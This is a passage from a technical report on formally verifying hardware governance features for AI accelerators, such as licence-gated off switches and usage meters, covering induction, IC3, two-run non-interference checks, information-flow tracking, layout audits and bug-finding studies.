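With an allowance of one, A starts and `reserved` becomes one, so B has to wait for another licence. The original property now holds. A designer could avoid the extra register by subtracting from the allowance when an operation starts, but then the block would have to restore the allowance for operations that the chip cancels. The original property would also fail, though harmlessly, because A's result would appear after the allowance had dropped to zero.

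### Induction and the missing invariant

Induction can show that the repaired circuit works forever, which searching longer and longer runs cannot do. It requires two checks. The first is that P holds in every initial state, and the second is that whenever P holds in a state, it also holds in every state that can come next. If both checks pass, P holds in cycle 0, therefore in cycle 1, and so on for every later cycle. Neither check involves a long run, so a 30-day licence is no harder to verify than a short one.

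The repaired switch fails the check on successive states, although it is correct. The tool reports a state in which the allowance is 1, `reserved` is 0, and stages 2 and 3 each hold an operation. P holds in this state, but one cycle later the allowance is 0 and another result appears. The real circuit can never reach this state, because `reserved` would be 2 with two operations under way. P doesn't constrain `reserved`, so the tool can't rule the state out.

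The engineer therefore adds an invariant, a statement that is true in every state the design can reach:

```
reserved = stage1 + stage2 + stage3   and   reserved ≤ allowance
```

The invariant holds at the start, when everything is zero. After that, `reserved` goes up when an operation enters the pipeline and down when one leaves, so the equation stays true. The value of `reserved` never exceeds the allowance, because an operation starts only if `reserved` is below the allowance, a result lowers both by one, and a licence raises only the allowance. P follows because if stage 3 holds an operation, `reserved` is at least 1, so the allowance must be too.

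One step in this argument is false for a real register because of the overflow described earlier. A new licence can make a nearly full allowance wrap around to less than `reserved`. The tool would find this immediately, because its check on successive states starts from any state that satisfies the invariant, including one that the chip would take years to reach. The designer would then have to make the block refuse any licence that would overflow the register.

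Engineers sometimes avoid looking for an invariant by using k-induction, which assumes that P held for k cycles in a row instead of just one. This rules out many unreachable states, but not those where `reserved` is too low. If `reserved` is one too low and the allowance is a million, P holds for about a million cycles before an unlicensed result appears, so k would have to be about a million.

### How IC3 finds an invariant

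IC3 is an algorithm that looks for the invariant automatically. It keeps a series of formulas called frames. Frame 0 describes the initial states. Frame *i* includes every state that the design can reach within *i* cycles, and usually many that it can't. Tan and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Look in the newest frame for a state that violates P or leads to a violation.
2. Ask a SAT solver whether any state in the frame before it can lead there in one cycle.
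3. If none can, drop as many details of the bad state as possible while it remains unreachable, and remove all states that fit the shorter description.
4. If one can, treat that earlier state as the bad one and go back a frame. If this leads all the way to frame 0, the property is false and the path is a counterexample.
5. When no bad states are left, add a new frame.

For the off switch, IC3 might start from the state that made induction fail. It could then work back through the pipeline and exclude every state in which `reserved` is zero while an operation is under way, whatever the allowance and the other registers hold. *A-IC3* (2026) describes how IC3 also pushes each exclusion into later frames where possible. Once two neighbouring frames are identical, the design can't leave the states they describe, so the frame is an invariant and the proof holds for all time.

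Anyone can check the finished invariant without trusting the program that found it, which could help a regulator who doesn't trust the chipmaker's tools. In *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a separate program certify every result of their model checker.

IC3 normally builds its invariants from statements about single bits, which is awkward for comparing numbers. On its own, the rule `reserved ≤ allowance` takes three such statements if `reserved` has two bits. If it has 14 bits, enough to count the operations under way in a much larger circuit, the rule takes 16,383. Su and colleagues describe an option that lets IC3 also refer to signals inside the logic, such as the output of a comparator. With this option, IC3 solved some problems that it couldn't solve with their other settings, but fewer overall (564 instead of 606 out of 840). An engineer who already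 knows the invariant can give it to the tool.

### Why proofs get hard, and what engineers leave out

Every additional register bit doubles the number of possible states. The repaired switch has 69 bits if the allowance is 64 bits wide, which makes 5.9 × 10²⁰ states. Adding a 128-bit nonce raises that to 2 × 10⁵⁹. IC3 doesn't go through states one at a time, but the invariant it needs may be too complicated to find.

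Su and colleagues ran rIC3 on 840 problems from three model-checking competitions, with a limit of one hour for each. It solved 606, ran out of time on 225 and out of memory on nine. Because the problems come from contests between tools, this 72% is not a reliable estimate of the success rate for ordinary chip designs. But rIC3 was the best of the eight programs they compared, so the unsolved problems give some idea of the limits of such programs.

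A design's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The property that Tan and colleagues checked compares two runs, so their gate counts include two copies of each design. Counted this way, the Rocket processor has 123,774 gates, and the older of their two model checkers proved the property in four seconds. Neither checker could handle the floating-point multiplier, which has only 18,128 gates. Multiplication mixes every input bit with many others, which leaves the solver few ways to simplify the problem. A block that checks public-key signatures is therefore likely to be hard to verify, because it has to multiply large numbers many times.

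Tools can often remove logic that has no effect on the property being checked, without changing the proof's outcome. In the off switch, the values that the pipeline computes don't affect when a result appears, so a tool can remove the arithmetic circuits and keep the three stage bits. If the chip skipped multiplications by zero, some of the data would affect the timing, and the tool would have to keep it.

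An engineer can also replace a circuit with a box whose output is arbitrary. Most of Petrie's block checks signatures, and this part is difficult to analyse. If `licence_valid` can take any value in every cycle, the model checker doesn't have to analyse it. A proof under these conditions also covers the real signature checker, whatever it outputs.

The simulation stub in an earlier section leaves the signal on for only one cycle. A box that can behave arbitrarily can leave it on for longer, so the model checker would find the double-counting fault.

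Other properties fail when an arbitrary box replaces the checker. The box can accept a forged licence, so the tool will report that the allowance rises without a genuine one. The box can also fail to respond, in which case a genuine licence never enables the logic. The engineer has to add assumptions that the checker accepts only genuine licences and responds within a set time, and someone then has to prove both assumptions for the real checker.

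When modules are proved separately, each proof assumes something about the neighbouring modules, and their proofs have to establish it. This can go wrong if the assumptions are circular. Suppose the proof for the signature checker assumes that the rest of the block doesn't change a licence during a check, and the proof for the rest of the block assumes that a check never takes more than a million cycles. If the checker exceeds that limit only when the licence changes, and the licence changes only when the checker exceeds the limit, both proofs may succeed although the combination fails. The engineer has to show that neither module can be the first to violate the other proof's assumption.

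### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

Suppose the firmware normally requests a new licence while the chip is still working. An engineer might then have the tool assume that licences arrive only when the pipeline is busy. But the pipeline can't become busy until a first licence has arrived, so no licence ever arrives, the allowance stays at zero, and the block never does any work. The tool proves that no result appears at zero allowance, and would prove it for the faulty version too.

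The usual safeguard is to ask the tool for an example of normal operation as well. In SystemVerilog, this could be:

```
cover property (@(posedge clk) stage3 && allowance == 1 ##1 allowance == 0);
```

The tool must find a run in which a result uses up the last of the allowance (`##1` means "one cycle later"). If it proves that no such run exists, one of the assumptions is too strong. The engineer can also put a known fault back into the design and confirm that the proof fails, just as mutants test a testbench.Once turned into assertions, the assumptions can be checked in whole-chip simulations, where the one about busy pipelines would fail on the first licence.

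Deliberate assumptions can also limit a result more than its headline suggests. None of the ten designs that Tan and colleagues checked has the property for all inputs. For one processor, Sodor, they allowed only certain simple instructions and no branches, the instructions that let a program do different things depending on its data. That is reasonable for studying those simple instructions, but it excludes almost every useful program. A proof about a usage meter would need to cover every possible program, since the chip's owner chooses what to run.

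### Proofs about OpenTitan's processor

The published results closest to a governance block concern security chips. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) checked a version of Ibex, the small open-source processor used in OpenTitan. Microsoft had extended this version with capabilities, which are memory addresses that carry their own limits and permissions. A program can pass on a capability with fewer permissions than the one it holds, but never with more. This resembles the rule that an allowance rises only with a licence.

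Researchers proved that a processor exchanges exactly the same data with memory as its official specification prescribes, for runs of any length. They used a commercial model checker and mostly k-induction. They found nearly all the invariants by hand, from the impossible states the tool reported when induction failed. To prove that the processor never gets stuck, they had to assume that memory answers within a fixed number of cycles.

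Ploix and colleagues found about 30 bugs, most of them in the new capability circuits. Four broke the rule that permissions can't grow. They also verified the original Ibex separately and found one bug, in the check of whether the processor may fetch an instruction from a given address. OpenTitan's test programme is unusually thorough, so this bug is a good argument for adding proofs to tests on circuits that enforce permissions. They considered proofs without a bound realistic because the processor is small and simple, with three pipeline stages and no cache.

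### Proofs that include the cryptography

A hardware security module is a device that does one sensitive job, such as signing certificates with a key that must never leave the device. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) introduced Knox, a framework for proving such a device correct down to the behaviour of its wires in every clock cycle. In three case studies, the proofs covered both the circuits and the software. But Knox compares the whole circuit directly with a short specification, and for public-key cryptography the two differ too much for the solver to handle.

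Its successor, Parfait, closes the gap between specification and circuit in steps. In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2024) put three versions of the software between the two: one in a language designed for proofs, one in C and one in assembly. They showed that each level matches the one above, using their own proofs for some steps and existing tools for others. In the last step, Parfait runs the assembly code and the circuit side by side with symbols instead of numbers, and regularly checks that their registers agree.

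The most demanding example signs messages with ECDSA, a common public-key method, on an Ibex processor. It consists of 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of hardware code, and the proof shows that it does nothing and reveals nothing beyond what a 40-line specification allows. The specification covers a 64-bit counter that the device uses to make each signature unique. The device stops signing when the counter is full, so the counter can't wrap around unnoticed the way the usage meter in an earlier section did.

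The proof took 500 lines for the signing software and about 310 for the hardware and its basic software. Checking the hardware part takes 80 hours because it has to follow tens of millions of clock cycles. It takes six minutes for a simpler device that hashes passwords. Athalye and colleagues moved the proofs to a different processor in two hours of work. They don't say how long the original proofs took, and they were developing the framework at the same time.

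This is close to the part of a usage meter that signs reports. An attacker in Parfait's threat model can put any digital signal on the device's inputs in any cycle. That assumption also suits a chip in its owner's hands. But the model excludes physical attacks, so the proof wouldn't cover the voltage glitches that Petrie expects. Athalye and colleagues also removed one kind of reset from the processor and replaced its multiplier with a simpler description, so the proof applies to the modified version.

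Parfait's specifications are deterministic, so they don't suit a block that draws a random nonce. Zhao (2024) extended the approach to security modules that contain a random number generator. Her proof method covers how the device uses random numbers, but not whether the physical generator is random.

### Mangrove, a small GPU with a proof

Model checkers search automatically. With a theorem prover, people (or increasingly AI systems) write the proof, and the program checks every step. Writing the proof takes more work, but a single proof can cover a whole family of designs.

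In *Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation*, Lee (2026) used the theorem prover Rocq to verify a small GPU called Mangrove. A GPU runs threads in groups called warps, and all the threads in a warp execute the same instruction. Lee proved that the computer controlling Mangrove sees only results that the instruction set allows. The proof holds for any number of warps and any number of threads per warp, as long as both are powers of two greater than one. A model checker would have to check each combination separately.

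The proof separates the processor core from the memory. Mangrove works on several instructions at once and may finish them in a different order from the one in the program, but the core's specification executes one instruction at a time and has no pipeline. Lee also proved, down to the level of the hardware, that a 22-instruction program for adding two lists of numbers always finishes and leaves the right sums in memory.

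Mangrove ran on an FPGA at 125 MHz, about half the clock speed of Vortex, an unverified open-source GPU. The table gives the results for eight warps of four threads. The last column assumes that Vortex runs at exactly twice Mangrove's clock speed.

| Benchmark | Mangrove, cycles | Vortex, cycles | Mangrove's running time relative to Vortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding lists | 9,136 | 19,530 | 0.94 |
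| Heavy arithmetic | 417,067 | 844,721 | 0.99 |
| Heavy memory use | 173,328 | 93,435 | 3.7 |
| Matrix multiplication | 293,025 | 125,037 | 4.7 |

Lee attributes the slow results to the lack of a data cache. Adding one would not require a new proof of the core. Lee's explanation is plausible, but matrix multiplication is the main job of an AI accelerator, and nobody has yet verified the cache that would speed it up.

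The thesis lists further limitations. Mangrove has a single core. The arithmetic units are placeholders in the proof, so the theorem assumes that they work. An unverified compiler produced the circuit on the FPGA, and Lee had translated the design by hand into the language that Rocq can reason about. A verified compiler produced a second version, which Lee did not use for the speed tests. Lee also altered about ten lines of the scheduler so that Vortex's benchmarks would run unchanged.

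For a governance feature, undefined behaviour may matter most. If a program breaks certain rules, for example by reading from a misaligned memory address, the specification allows the hardware to do anything from then on. This is normal for programmers who want their software to work, but someone trying to cheat a usage meter could break those rules on purpose, and the theorem would not cover what followed. A proof for a meter would need a specification that requires the count to stay correct even when programs break the rules.

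Generative AI wrote many of Mangrove's proof scripts. Lee argues that this is safe because Rocq checks the proofs, so people need to audit only the statement of the theorem. If AI reduces the work of writing proofs, more designs may get them. Lee criticises model checking because nothing guarantees that separate assertions together capture what people mean by "correct". The criticism is fair for the off switch, whose six formulas don't together imply that a stolen chip is worthless. A theorem prover would help only if somebody stated that aim precisely.

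### What is provable today

None of these proofs concerns a governance feature, so any judgement about one is an extrapolation. For a single block like Petrie's, most of the requirements from the earlier section look provable with existing tools:

| Requirement | What the proof needs |
|---|---|
| The allowance is zero at power-on | A check of one clock cycle |
| The block does no work at zero allowance | Induction with an invariant such as the one above |
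| The allowance rises only with a genuine licence | A proof of the signature checker |
| One licence counts once | Model checking with an arbitrary checker, and the assumption that nonces don't repeat |
| Each operation costs exactly one | Induction, and a design that handles overflow |
| A genuine licence eventually enables the logic | A time limit for the checker that holds even during a flood of fake licences |

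The signature checker is the hard part to verify. Parfait shows that a proof can include public-key cryptography, but that cryptography runs as software on a small processor. Petrie's blocks would do the same kind of calculation in a dedicated circuit, which would need a new proof. A designer could instead put a small verified processor in each block, but that would probably exceed the budget of 40,000 transistors. A guarantee processor has room for more circuitry, so it could reuse Parfait's approach more directly.

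A complete proof of a data-centre accelerator is not yet feasible. The closest is Mangrove, which has a single core, no cache and unverified arithmetic. Tan and colleagues say that formal security verification has been limited to small systems. Their largest example has about 600,000 gates per copy, while designs for AI training now reach 50 billion.

A governance feature may not need a complete proof. A meter can count operations at a port correctly even if the multiplier behind the port gives wrong results. But proving that no work avoids the meter depends on the rest of the chip, so a small, well-verified block helps least with that property.

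## Checking for uncounted work, ungated work and leaks

Checking a usage meter or an off switch in isolation can't show that the meter counts all the chip's work or that the switch can stop all of it. It also can't rule out that the user's data affect what either circuit sends out, since those data may reach the circuit from anywhere on the chip.

### Comparing two runs

The earlier formula for an off switch, `allowance = 0 → ¬work`, depends on a signal called `work`. If an engineer takes that signal from one port, the formula doesn't cover a second port. The engineer can check the chip without listing every route by comparing two runs with the allowance at zero in both but different data in each. If the arithmetic units produce different results, the chip has processed the data, whatever route they took.

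The table gives this requirement and two similar ones. The small numbers 1 and 2 stand for the two runs, `out` for the values leaving the arithmetic units, `n` for the number of operations that finish in a cycle, and `report` for the wires that carry the meter's report.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The chip does no work while the switch is off | G (allowance₁ = 0 ∧ allowance₂ = 0) → G (out₁ = out₂) |
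| The chip does no work while the count stands still | G (count₁′ = count₁ ∧ count₂′ = count₂) → G (out₁ = out₂) |
| The report reveals nothing about the data except the number of operations | G (n₁ = n₂) → G (report₁ = report₂) |

For the first row, the engineer must choose the outputs and inputs carefully. If `out` included everything that leaves the chip, no usable chip would satisfy the formula. Petrie suggests, for example, that a small on-chip processor could collect the nonces and hand out the licences, and this processor would have to run while the switch is off. The two runs must also be allowed to start with different data in memory. Otherwise a chip could keep working on a job it loaded before its licence ran out, and the two runs would still match.

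The check in the second row catches only work that the meter misses completely. The two-port meter from the section on coverage passes this check because its count rises when both ports fire, though by too little. The engineer therefore also needs to check the exact rule `count′ = count + n`, with `n` measured at the arithmetic units.

In the third row, both runs use the same signing key and receive the same requests at the same time. The formula compares their wires in every cycle, so a report that arrives one cycle later in one run than in the other violates it. Timing matters because a delay caused by the user's data would reveal something about that data.

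The third formula still permits one leak. If the meter does not count the multiplications by zero that the chip skips, data with more zeros produce a lower count. The condition `n₁ = n₂` is then false, so the formula allows the reports to differ. A stricter formula would require the same report whenever the program is the same. A chip that skips zeros could satisfy it only by counting the skipped operations too.

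A similar comparison can reveal tampering. Two runs with the same work but different writes to the chip's settings should give the same count. The counts might differ if the settings were accessible through an unprotected port like NVDLA's.

No assertion about a single run can express these requirements. A recording in which the meter reports 1,000 operations in cycle 5,000 doesn't show what the meter would have reported for other data. A property that compares runs is called a hyperproperty. Non-interference is the hyperproperty that changing certain inputs never changes certain outputs.

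### Two copies of the design

Most tools check one run at a time, so engineers turn the comparison into an ordinary property by building a larger design that contains two copies of the original. This is called self-composition. For the third row, the setup is roughly:

```
copy 1: data A     copy 2: data B
both:   same key, same requests
assume  n1 == n2
assert  report1 == report2
```

*Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form for a circuit without registers. The circuit f must satisfy f(P, S) = f(P, S′) for all P, S and S′, where P is the inputs that both copies share, and S and S′ are the inputs that may differ. With registers, the two copies' outputs must match in every cycle.

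The second copy doubles the number of register bits and so squares the number of possible states. The small off switch in the previous section would go from 69 bits to 138, or from 5.9 × 10²⁰ states to 3.5 × 10⁴¹. IC3 is often slowed more by having to prove that matching registers in the two copies stay equal. It normally works bit by bit, and each bit can differ in two ways (1 in the first copy and 0 in the second, or the reverse). Proving that two 64-bit registers are always equal therefore takes at least 128 steps.

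SecIC3, the version of IC3 that Tan and colleagues built for such designs, reduces this computation in two ways. It adds one bit for each pair of registers, which is on when the two differ, so a single step can show that they never differ. Whenever it rules out a state, it also rules out the same state with the two copies swapped.

The largest design tested with SecIC3 was a secure enclave, a circuit that computes on encrypted data, with about 600,000 gates per copy. The older of the two model checkers that SecIC3 builds on had covered only seven cycles when it reached its one-hour limit. With the new bit for each register pair, it finished the proof in about two seconds. The newer checker took 92 seconds without the changes and was no faster with them. On the eight designs SecIC3 could prove, its best time was between 2 and 49 times faster than the best time of the unmodified checkers.

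It still ran out of time on the floating-point multiplier and divider, though it got one cycle further than the original checkers on the multiplier and 41 cycles further on the divider. Both checks tested whether the input values affect when the result is ready. Data could also leak into a meter's report through this kind of timing dependence.

Replacing the multiplier with an arbitrary box, as in the previous section, doesn't solve this. The boxes in the two copies could finish at different times, so the tool would report a leak. The engineer would have to assume that they finish together, which is what the proof about the multiplier was supposed to show.

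### Marking signals instead of copying them

Information-flow tracking needs only one copy of the design. The engineer gives every signal a mark, which is on if certain inputs may have influenced that signal. Extra logic computes the marks as the design runs.

Take an AND gate with inputs `a` and `b`, whose output is 1 only if both are 1. There are two common rules for its output mark:

```
cautious:  mark_out = mark_a or mark_b
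precise:   mark_out = (mark_a and mark_b) or (mark_a and b) or (a and mark_b)
```

Suppose `a` is a marked bit of the user's data and `b` is an unmarked signal from an off switch that lets the data through.

| Switch signal `b` | Output | Cautious mark | Precise mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, whatever the data | on | off |
| 1 | the same as `a` | on | on |

In the first row, the data can't affect the output, so the cautious rule gives a false alarm. With that rule, a working off switch looks the same as a missing one. The precise rule distinguishes them, but as written here it takes five two-input gates, while the cautious rule takes one.

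Even the precise rule can raise false alarms because it is applied to one gate at a time. In an example from Fan and colleagues, two signals can never both be 1 because one requires an input `c` to be 1 and the other requires it to be 0. An AND gate that combines them therefore always outputs 0. But if `c` is marked, both signals can be marked too, and the precise rule then marks the output. Comparing two copies avoids this error because it uses the actual outputs.

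Marks have an advantage over ordinary tests because an output that stays unmarked would have been the same for any values of the marked inputs, as long as the unmarked inputs stayed the same. An engineer could hold the licence inputs fixed, start with an allowance of zero, and mark everything else the owner controls. If the arithmetic units stayed unmarked for a million cycles, that single run would cover every program and all data for those cycles. It wouldn't cover fake licences, which need the proofs about the block itself, or anything after the millionth cycle. Marking so much would probably also produce many false alarms to investigate.

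Fan and colleagues measured the trade-off on six open-source processor cores, the largest of which has about 136,000 cells (small units such as adders and selectors). They marked the data in the registers and checked whether a mark reached the signal indicating that an instruction had finished. Each core ran 200,000 tests of 50 instructions, drawn at random from those whose timing should not depend on the data. The table shows geometric means relative to the same core without marks.

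| Tracking logic | Cells | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious rule everywhere | not given | 67 times |
| Precise rule, one mark per bit | 5.6 times | 35 times |
| Precise rule, one mark per number | 5.0 times | 6.2 times |
| Precise only where needed | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |

The cautious rule was the slowest overall because checking its false alarms took more than 70% of the time. Fan and colleagues' method, in the last row, starts with the cautious rule and makes it more precise wherever it causes a false alarm. In the final tests, this method gave at most two false alarms per core. Most of the corrections concerned multiplexers, where the cautious rule marks the output even if the marked input isn't selected.

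None of the cores leaked in these tests. When Fan and colleagues included instructions whose timing does depend on the data, their method found real leaks. However, the tests left out the memory, and random instructions are a poor substitute for the ones an owner would choose to hide work.

For a chip the size of a data-centre accelerator, gate count may matter more than simulation speed, because emulators can hold only a limited number of gates. Precise marks for every bit increased the gate count to 3.8 times the original on average, while the new method increased it by 4%. At the same ratios, a 50-billion-gate design would grow to about 190 billion gates with precise marks and 52 billion with the new method. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large accelerator.

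### Flows that the design needs

Some secrets have to influence an output. A meter's signature depends on its private key, so a tracking tool would flag a leak every time the meter signs a report. The engineer has to allow this flow without allowing others.

Tan, Biernacki and colleagues (2023), in *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures*, faced the same problem with a small enclave that decrypts data, computes on them, and encrypts the result. In the model they checked, they replaced the encrypted result with an arbitrary value once encryption was complete. This removed the permitted flow and left all others in place. They then used a commercial tool to look for any remaining route from the decrypted data or the key to the enclave's outputs. They tested three sound designs and four with deliberate flaws:

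| Design | Register bits | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,544 | No leak | 0.1 s |
| Smaller encryption circuit | 1,412 | No leak | 0.1 s |
| Stores recently decrypted values | 12,784 | No leak | 0.1 s |
| Outputs half-encrypted data | 1,412 | Data and key leak | 109 s |
| Multiplies faster when a number is zero | 6,737 | Timing reveals data | 63 s |
| Stores values in a place that depends on their sign | 12,752 | Timing reveals data | 402 s |
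| Decryption time depends on the key | 4,328 | Timing reveals key | 0.1 s |

The three proofs were quick because no wiring connected the secrets to the outputs once the permitted flow was gone, so the tool didn't need to search the design's states. A meter's designer could aim for the same result by giving the meter only a "finished" signal from each arithmetic unit and no connection to the data. The data could then affect the report only by changing when an operation finishes, as in the design with fast multiplication by zero.

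The proof is valid only if the engineer allows the flow at the right point. The smaller encryption circuit's output is safe only after its tenth and final round. If the engineer had allowed the output after the ninth, the tool would have missed a real leak. The proof also assumes that the encryption is strong. Similarly, a proof about a meter would have to assume that a signature doesn't reveal the key. The study's results cover only designs no larger than such enclaves.

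### How far the marks got

A test in which no mark reaches the output may mean that the design is safe or that the test never tried the relevant route. Meza and Kastner (2023), in *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification*, proposed ways to distinguish these cases. They draw the design as a graph in which each signal is a point and each assignment in the RTL is a link, and then measure:

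- **Connectivity:** whether any route leads from the secret to the output
- **Path activation:** the share of those routes that information took during the test
- **Proximity:** the smallest number of links between a marked signal and the output
- **Flow rate:** how many mark bits turned on at the output in a given time

They tried this on the OpenTitan circuit that controls the chip's write-once memory. The graph had 11,579 signals and 32,084 links, and the secret was a fixed key that encrypts other keys. Six of the circuit's 19 outputs had no connection to the key. Marks reached 11 outputs during one basic test. Some of these flows are probably intended, since several outputs deliver keys the circuit has decrypted. One of the 11, a bus output, stayed unmarked for the first three quarters of the test, so a shorter test would have missed that flow.

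The other two outputs were connected to the key, but no mark came closer to them than 26 links. An ordinary pass-or-fail check would list them alongside the six unconnected outputs, although the test had shown much less about them. In a test of an off switch, proximity could also help show where the marks stopped. If they all stopped at security blocks, that would be good evidence that the switch works, but if they stopped elsewhere, the test may not have exercised that route.

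### Auditing ten thousand blocks

Petrie recognises that an attacker might look for work that no security block controls. He proposes auditing the physical layout and making sure that several blocks control every path for computation or data, but he doesn't describe how to do this.

Part of such an audit could be an ordinary graph search. A program would extract the connections from the layout, mark where work enters and where results leave, and find the route between them that crosses the fewest security blocks. If that route crosses three, two faulty blocks alone cannot open a route. On a chip with 10,000 such blocks, one search would cover all 49,995,000 pairs, which are far too many to simulate separately.

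The search doesn't have to list every route, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of connections. A 50-billion-gate design with two inputs per gate has about 100 billion connections. At eight bytes each, they take up 800 gigabytes, which a large server can hold.

The first check would probably find a route from input to output that passes through none of the blocks. Settings, status signals and the circuits that deliver licences all need connections that bypass the blocks, and some of these link inputs to outputs. Someone would then have to determine which of these routes can carry useful work.

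Experience with much smaller designs suggests that this would take the most work. *Augmented Symbolic Execution for Information Flow in Hardware Designs* (Ryan, Gregoire and Sturton, 2023) uses the same kind of graph as Meza and Kastner. A route in the graph may not carry information, either because its steps need conditions that never occur together or because the signal cancels itself out. For each route, the paper's tool looks for inputs that send information along it or for a reason that no input can.

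The graph had 19,060 routes for one signal of a 16-bit microcontroller. The tool ran for three and a half days and found suitable inputs for about 90% of them. In samples from three designs, it settled 86–90% of the routes. An auditor would have to treat the rest as possibly ungated.

An auditor who can say exactly where useful results leave the chip would have far fewer routes to examine. For example, only 58 of the 19,060 routes led to the debug port in violation of a security rule, and 46 of those turned out to be real.

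Combining the graph with model checking also removes some false alarms. *SoftFlow* (Reimann, Wiesner and colleagues, 2023) started with 3,776 routes by which a key might leave a small processor, and used a model checker to rule out 857. Only 32 routes remained under the further assumption that the processor runs one particular program. An auditor of a governance feature couldn't make that assumption, and would be left with the 2,919 routes that the model checker did not rule out.

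An automated audit also has to show that each block stops what passes through it when its allowance runs out. If a block that steers packets left or right instead sends them all left, the graph still shows every route through it as gated. Ruling this out requires the two-run check, but only once for each type of block and the logic it controls.

Accelerators contain many identical units, which could also make the rest manageable. An engineer could show that every route through one unit crosses enough blocks and then check the wiring between units. Circuits that run across the whole chip, such as those for debugging and factory testing, would need separate checks. Design software often adds the factory-test connections after it has translated the RTL into gates, so an audit of the RTL alone would miss them. This is a good reason to audit the layout, as Petrie proposes. But an auditor would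 probably need the RTL too, because its conditions are no longer visible in the layout, which makes it harder to judge from the layout alone whether a suspicious route is real.

Customers may also worry that the blocks could secretly send out data. Preventing this is one of Petrie's goals. He expects the nonces to add up to about 10 kilobytes of output, which he says may cause concern, especially in data centres cut off from outside networks. But with 128-bit nonces, 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes each time. A customer can't tell by looking at a nonce whether it is random or contains encrypted data.

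The design can be checked for leaks of user data through the nonces by proving that two runs with different user data but the same values from the random generator always produce the same nonces. If no wiring connects the data to the circuit that makes the nonces, the proof could be as quick as those for the sound enclaves. It would not cover physical effects, such as a heavy workload changing the supply voltage and thereby the generator's output, because RTL does not model voltage.

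## Planted bugs, published chip errors and industry surveys

A method that could find a fault may miss it if nobody wrote the right property or tried the right input. To measure how often this happens, researchers need a design whose faults they already know. The simplest way to get one is to plant faults in a design.

### Bugs planted in an open-source chip

Hack@DAC is a competition in which teams search chip designs for security bugs. *HardFails* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2019) describes a round with 54 teams, 47 from universities and seven from industry. With help from Intel, the organisers added security functions, such as a password on the debug port, to two open-source designs and planted bugs modelled on published vulnerabilities. They told the teams what the chip should protect and what an attacker could do. The teams had two months for the simpler design and eight hours for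 the final one, PULPissimo, a small chip with a single processor.

Dessouky and colleagues also ran a commercial proof tool on PULPissimo. They list 31 bugs in this chip, 21 of them planted and ten already in the design.

| Found by | Planted bugs (21) | Natural bugs (10) |
|---|---|---|
| The teams, by reading the code and simulating it | 10 | 9 |
| The proof tool | 9 | 6 |
| At least one of the two | 16 | 10 |
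| Neither | 5 | 0 |

Only the planted bugs give a detection rate. The natural ones are on the list because somebody noticed them, and nobody knows how many others the design contained. (The paper is inconsistent about one of the ten, which it credits to the participants but also marks as missed by them.)

The two approaches mostly found different bugs. Only three of the planted bugs were found by both, so using both raised the detection rate from just under half to 76%. Professionals with months to work would presumably do better than teams with eight hours, but Dessouky and colleagues consider these results a best case because commercial chips are far more complicated.

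Several of the bugs resemble faults that a meter or an off switch could have:

| Bug in PULPissimo | Similar fault in a governance feature | Proof tool | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| The debug port checks only 31 of the password's 32 bits | The block ignores part of the nonce | found | missed |
| The password check doesn't reset after a success | One licence counts many times | found | found |
| The real-time clock keeps the wrong time | The meter miscounts | found | missed |
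| The debug unit's reset doesn't work | The allowance isn't zero at power-on | missed | found |
| Ordinary programs can write to a privileged register | The user can change the meter's settings | missed | found |
| The encryption unit doesn't work | The block rejects every licence | missed | missed |
| Unprotected memory holds an encryption key | The user can read the meter's signing key | missed | missed |

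No team found the password bug, but the proof tool did. Flipping one bit at a time, as in the earlier nonce example, would also have exposed it within 32 attempts.

The tool's own misses had little to do with how much code a bug involved. It found overlapping address ranges that involved 68 modules and 14,635 lines of code, but 12 of the 16 bugs it missed were each in a single module. Missing or inadequate properties probably explain many of these misses. Rogers and colleagues later used the same tool with their own properties and caught more of the same 31 bugs.

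The tool also has a mode that checks whether information can travel from one point to another. This mode found six of the 31 bugs, all of which ordinary properties had also caught. Many of the others, such as a fault that makes the processor hang, don't involve information reaching the wrong place.

Three of the five bugs that escaped both searches were in or around the encryption unit, which matters because Petrie's blocks are mostly cryptography. The exposed key shows a limit of checking only the circuits. Firmware decides where in memory the key goes and which parts of memory are protected, so the RTL alone can't show whether the key is safe. A meter whose firmware loads its signing key would have the same problem.

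Dessouky and colleagues found further natural bugs in Ariane, a larger open-source processor. In one, accessing forbidden memory took a different number of cycles than accessing a nonexistent address, which could help an attacker map the memory. They wrote in 2019 that standard industry tools couldn't express such a timing property. The two-run comparisons in the previous section can express such properties, although the published examples are still small.

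Planted bugs may be easier to find than designers' honest mistakes, which may be in lines that look unimportant. For example, most teams quickly spotted a security setting that the organisers had fixed at 1 under a slightly wrong name, because the setting's name suggested that it was worth attacking.

For the same reason, planting bugs in a copy of an off switch could show a regulator that a verification team is bad at finding bugs, but a good score wouldn't establish how many are left. Suppose the team finds 18 of 20 planted bugs, plus nine natural ones that nobody knew about. If natural bugs are as likely to be found as planted ones, the nine are about 90% of the natural bugs, and about one remains. If they are half as likely to be found, there were about 20 natural bugs, and about 11 remain.

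### Language models as bug finders

Language models might help supply missing properties, since they can suggest statements to check from a specification. They can also search RTL for suspicious code. Hasan and colleagues list tools for both purposes, including LISA and STELLAR, which write assertions, and LASHED, which combines a language model with conventional program analysis to look for known types of weakness. Other tools propose repairs. In one experiment cited by Hasan and colleagues, a group of language models produced better fixes for a set of security bugs than earlier automated tools had.

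Their survey gives no detection or false-alarm rates for these tools. They consider it an open question which benchmarks and criteria would make AI-assisted security verification trustworthy, and they insist that simulation or proof should confirm whatever a model produces.

According to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of the 604 engineers and other participants surveyed already use AI in verification beyond trials, though only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated. They mainly use it for debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage. The benefits they reported most often were better productivity and faster debugging, neither of which measures how many more bugs they find.

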